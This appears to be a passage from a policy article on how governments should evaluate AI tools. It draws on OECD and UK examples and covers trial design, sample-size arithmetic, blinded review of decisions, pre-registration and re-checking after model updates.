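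Half of the countries, 18 in all, said they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential savings. At least eight of them must therefore be relying on evidence other than their own studies. The OECD wonders whether expectations and pressure are driving adoption more than demonstrated value.

The figure of 10 is generous because the survey counted forecasts, such as a ministry's estimate of next year's savings, as well as studies of actual results. But the answers cover 2023 and 2024, before most trials of office assistants had published results, and leave out the United States and Germany, so the number today is probably higher.

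The OECD also warns of "audit washing", meaning audits that create false confidence. If an auditor confirms only that a ministry's chatbot has a privacy policy, a named owner and a risk register, the ministry can still describe the chatbot as audited, and citizens may reasonably think that somebody checked its answers. The OECD's own list of notable examples has a similar weakness. In it, the OECD praises Iceland's chatbot for addressing 90% of citizens' correspondence, which counts cases handled and doesn't show how many people got what they needed.

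### Who does the measuring

Much of the evidence on AI's value comes from people who want it to succeed. The British government's AI plan of January 2025 included a claim that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. In October 2026 a minister told Parliament that this figure came from a report Google had commissioned (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's own later estimate is £55–140 billion in 2030, with a central figure of £120 billion, and the minister called even that "hugely uncertain". The two estimates may not define the gain in the same way, but officials had used the larger one for more than a year.

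Departments have a similar interest in their own projects. A minister has announced the project, and an official's promotion and next year's budget may depend on it. In its June 2026 report, the Commons science committee worried that civil servants learn from exaggerated savings that over-optimism is rewarded more than honesty. It also found that the government's data on its digital spending were too poor to hold anyone to account.

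Selective reporting can distort the evidence without anyone lying. Suppose an agency pilots a useless tool in ten places, and chance alone typically moves each result up or down by five percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will show a gain of nearly eight percentage points. A case study of that pilot would make the tool look effective, even though every number in it would be true.

The usual remedy is to have one organization build the tool and another test it. The UK Statistics Authority's review of public service productivity describes an attempt at this by the Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Institute researchers interviewed senior officials to find frequent, repetitive work, and chose two processes. The first was answering staff questions about recruitment rules, for which the department would build a chatbot and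 the institute would evaluate it. The second was finding the right documents to answer policy questions, for which the institute would build the prototype itself.

The first arrangement is sounder, and the first process is also easier to evaluate because recruitment rules are written down, so a reviewer can mark an answer right or wrong. A policy question seldom has one correct set of documents, and the institute would be judging its own product unless someone else evaluated it.

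Excluding suppliers entirely would be a mistake, because they know the tool best and hold the records of how people used it. Google took part in the Sierra Leone trial of its tutor but left the scoring to an outside firm. Auditors may not be able to run a trial, but they are well placed to check that an evaluator was independent, followed its plan, and published every pilot.

### The case for moving faster

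Opponents of strict testing make a good argument that delay also does harm. The OECD counts failing to adopt AI as a risk, because citizens miss out on better services. If an AI system would cut the wait for a benefit from eight weeks to one, each year spent testing it makes another year's claimants wait seven extra weeks.

Tools also go out of date while researchers study them. In January 2025 the British government launched a set of AI tools for officials. By May 2026 it had closed four of them, and the responsible minister said newer, widely available products had overtaken several, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). One of the four, Redbox, closed almost five months before its evaluation came out.

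A trial also adds work for managers who are already short of time. In a pilot survey that the UK Statistics Authority describes, 41% of public organizations said they had too little time to think about or make improvements in how they are managed.

Whether a trial is worth the delay depends on how likely the AI is to do harm that nobody would otherwise notice. Take an invented agency with 102 benefits offices and a three-year contract for an AI system. If the system works, it saves $2 million per office each year. If it doesn't, it costs the public $4 million per office each year, mostly in wrong refusals that never appear in the agency's accounts. Let p be the chance that it doesn't work. The agency can give it to every office now, or give it to half of them for a year and then expand or cancel it. The average value per office over three years, in millions of dollars, is

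every office now: 3 × (2 − 6p)
trial first: ½ × (2 − 6p) + 2 × 2(1 − p)

The trial and immediate adoption are worth the same when p is 1/11, or about 9%, and the trial is better when p is higher. With p at 20%, for example, the trial is worth $3.6 million per office and immediate adoption $2.4 million. With p at 2%, immediate adoption is better by about $0.8 million per office.

So an agency can reasonably skip the trial for a tool that helps officials search their own files, but not for one that refuses people money. The calculation also makes trials look less worthwhile than they are, because it assumes the agency could equip all 102 offices on the first day. If installation and training would take a year anyway, some offices have to wait, and choosing the order by lottery costs almost nothing.

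### One service, in random order

A sound evaluation starts with one service, from beginning to end. For the agency, this means everything from a claimant's application to the money reaching her account, because a tool that speeds up one step may only lengthen the queue at the next. The Turing Institute's work with the transport department is a useful model for choosing the service, since frequent, repetitive work produces many similar cases to compare.

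The agency then divides its offices by lottery. It could assign individual caseworkers instead, but those with the AI would show it to colleagues without it, and both groups draw on the same pile of claims. Assigning offices has a cost, though. Caseworkers in one office share a manager and a local population, so their results resemble one another. If each office has m caseworkers, and a share c of all the variation in output lies between offices, the number of people the trial effectively has is

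people in the trial/(1 + (m − 1) × c)

With 100 offices of 50 caseworkers each and c at 0.2, the 5,000 caseworkers provide about as much evidence as 460 independent ones. A department's trial with thousands of participants may therefore provide much less evidence than it seems to.

If every office must get the AI eventually, the agency can randomize the order in which they get it, as the Wisconsin trial of AI scribes did with clinicians. The analysts then have to adjust for the time of year. More offices have the AI in December than in June, so if claims always rise in winter, a comparison that ignores the season would attribute the winter increase to the AI. The comparison also ends when the last office gets the AI, unless a few agree to wait longer.

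Both groups need the same records from the systems staff already use, such as when each claim arrived and when it was decided. Diaries and surveys can add detail, but the trials of office assistants showed that people's estimates of their own time can be far off. The records should go back at least a year before the AI was introduced, which old computer systems make difficult. In 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told the committee it couldn't even rank the government's old systems by priority because its data were incomplete and out of date, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

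### How many offices it takes

Suppose the agency wants to detect a 5% gain in claims decided per employee, and offices typically differ from the average by 15%. The difference between two groups of n offices then has a standard error, its typical error from chance, of

15% × √(2/n)

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For that, the true gain has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the missed gains). Solving for n gives

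n = 2 × 2.8² × (15/5)² ≈ 141

so the trial needs about 141 offices in each group, or 282 in total. Few services have that many.

Past records greatly reduce the number of offices needed, because an office that was quick last year is usually quick this year. If the correlation between the two years is r, last year's output explains a share r² of this year's differences, and the analysts can remove it. With r at 0.8, that share is 64%, which leaves 36% of the variation. The number needed in each group then falls from 141 to about 51 (0.36 × 141), which is why the invented agency has 102 offices.

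| True average gain | Offices per group, without past records | Offices per group, with past records (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 882 | 318 |
| 2.5% | 564 | 203 |
| 5% | 141 | 51 |
| 10% | 35 | 13 |

A trial needs more offices when fewer caseworkers use the AI. If the AI raises output by 5% for those who use it, but only half do, the average gain is 2.5% and the trial needs four times as many offices as it would if everyone used it. Analysts can't simply drop the people who ignored the tool, because those who used it were probably different to begin with.

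Small trials can miss real gains and overstate the ones they detect. With 20 offices in each group and no past records, only a measured gain of more than about 9% would be statistically significant. A real gain of 5% would produce a significant result less than one time in five, and when it did, the published figure would average about 12%, more than twice the real gain.

Where an AI system decides claims by itself, the agency can randomize individual claims instead of whole offices. A single office with 50,000 claims a year then has plenty of cases. This works well for measuring errors and speed per claim, but it won't show how the office as a whole adapts, such as whether managers replace staff who leave.

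### Judging quality without knowing who decided

Experienced caseworkers should review a sample of decisions from both groups without knowing which are the AI's. Because an AI's letters may be easy to recognize, reviewers should see the facts, the decision and the reasons in one standard layout.

The agency also has to say how much worse the AI could be and still be acceptable. In the benefits office from earlier, if a wrong decision costs the claimant $5,000, two extra errors per 100 claims cancel the whole saving. To show that the AI is less than that much worse, the agency needs

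n = 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² × e(1 − e)/g²

reviewed decisions in each group, where e is the caseworkers' error rate and g is the tolerable increase. The formula assumes the AI is in fact as accurate as the caseworkers. With e at 4% and g at 2 points, n is about 1,200. At half an hour per review and $36 an hour, all 2,400 reviews would cost about $43,000, or 2% of what the AI saves the office in a year. Halving the tolerable increase to 1 point quadruples the number of reviews, which would still cost only about $170,000.

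Before using the AI on new claims, the agency can test it on claims that caseworkers have already decided. Reviewers compare the two sets of decisions, and no claimant is at risk if the AI does badly.

### Costs, and a plan written in advance

The costs should include everything the agency pays for because of the AI, such as training, checking, security and appeals, as well as the time claimants spend correcting mistakes. The evaluation should use the price the agency will pay for the AI after the trial. An American agency that tested ChatGPT at a dollar a year would have learned very little about its bill under the later metered prices.

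Before the first office starts, the agency should publish what it will measure, how it will analyze the results, and what result would lead it to expand or cancel the system. If it measures 20 unrelated things and the AI affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Naming one or two main measures in advance prevents officials from choosing whichever one happened to look significant.

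The choice of main outcome matters as much as the statistics. Ramos (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, argues that the useful question is whether AI improves people's experience of government. Americans miss out on more than $140 billion a year in federal benefits for which they are eligible, partly because claiming is so hard, yet a significant share of federal AI is used to find fraud and other risks. Catching fraud improves the budget, but if AI helped people claim just 1% of those benefits, federal spending would rise by $1.4 billion, and the AI would look like a failure in a trial that measured only savings.

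A minister said in March 2026 that the English courts service's decisions on expanding AI transcription would depend on an evaluation of efficiency, quality and users' experience, according to Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026). These criteria are sensible, but minutes saved would be the wrong main measure because the main reason for transcribing hearings is to make justice more open.

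### Checking again a year later

A trial measures one version of a tool in its first months. Staff later get better at using it or stop checking its output, and the supplier may replace the underlying model. The agency should therefore keep the claims that reviewers have already judged. When a new model arrives, the agency can run it on the same claims within a day, and reviewers need to check only the decisions that changed. This keeps the evaluation largely up to date, although the new model could still change how staff work. The supplier must not train its models on those claims, because that would invalidate the test.

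Regularly reviewing a small sample can reveal sudden failures. If reviewers check 300 of the AI's decisions every three months and its usual error rate is 4%, they will find about 12 errors, give or take three or four. A fault that raised the rate to 10% would produce about 30, more than chance would plausibly explain. A rise from 4% to 5% would add only three, and the reviewers would probably miss it. To catch a slow decline like that, the agency would have to keep sending some randomly chosen claims to caseworkers and pay for a much larger review every year or two.
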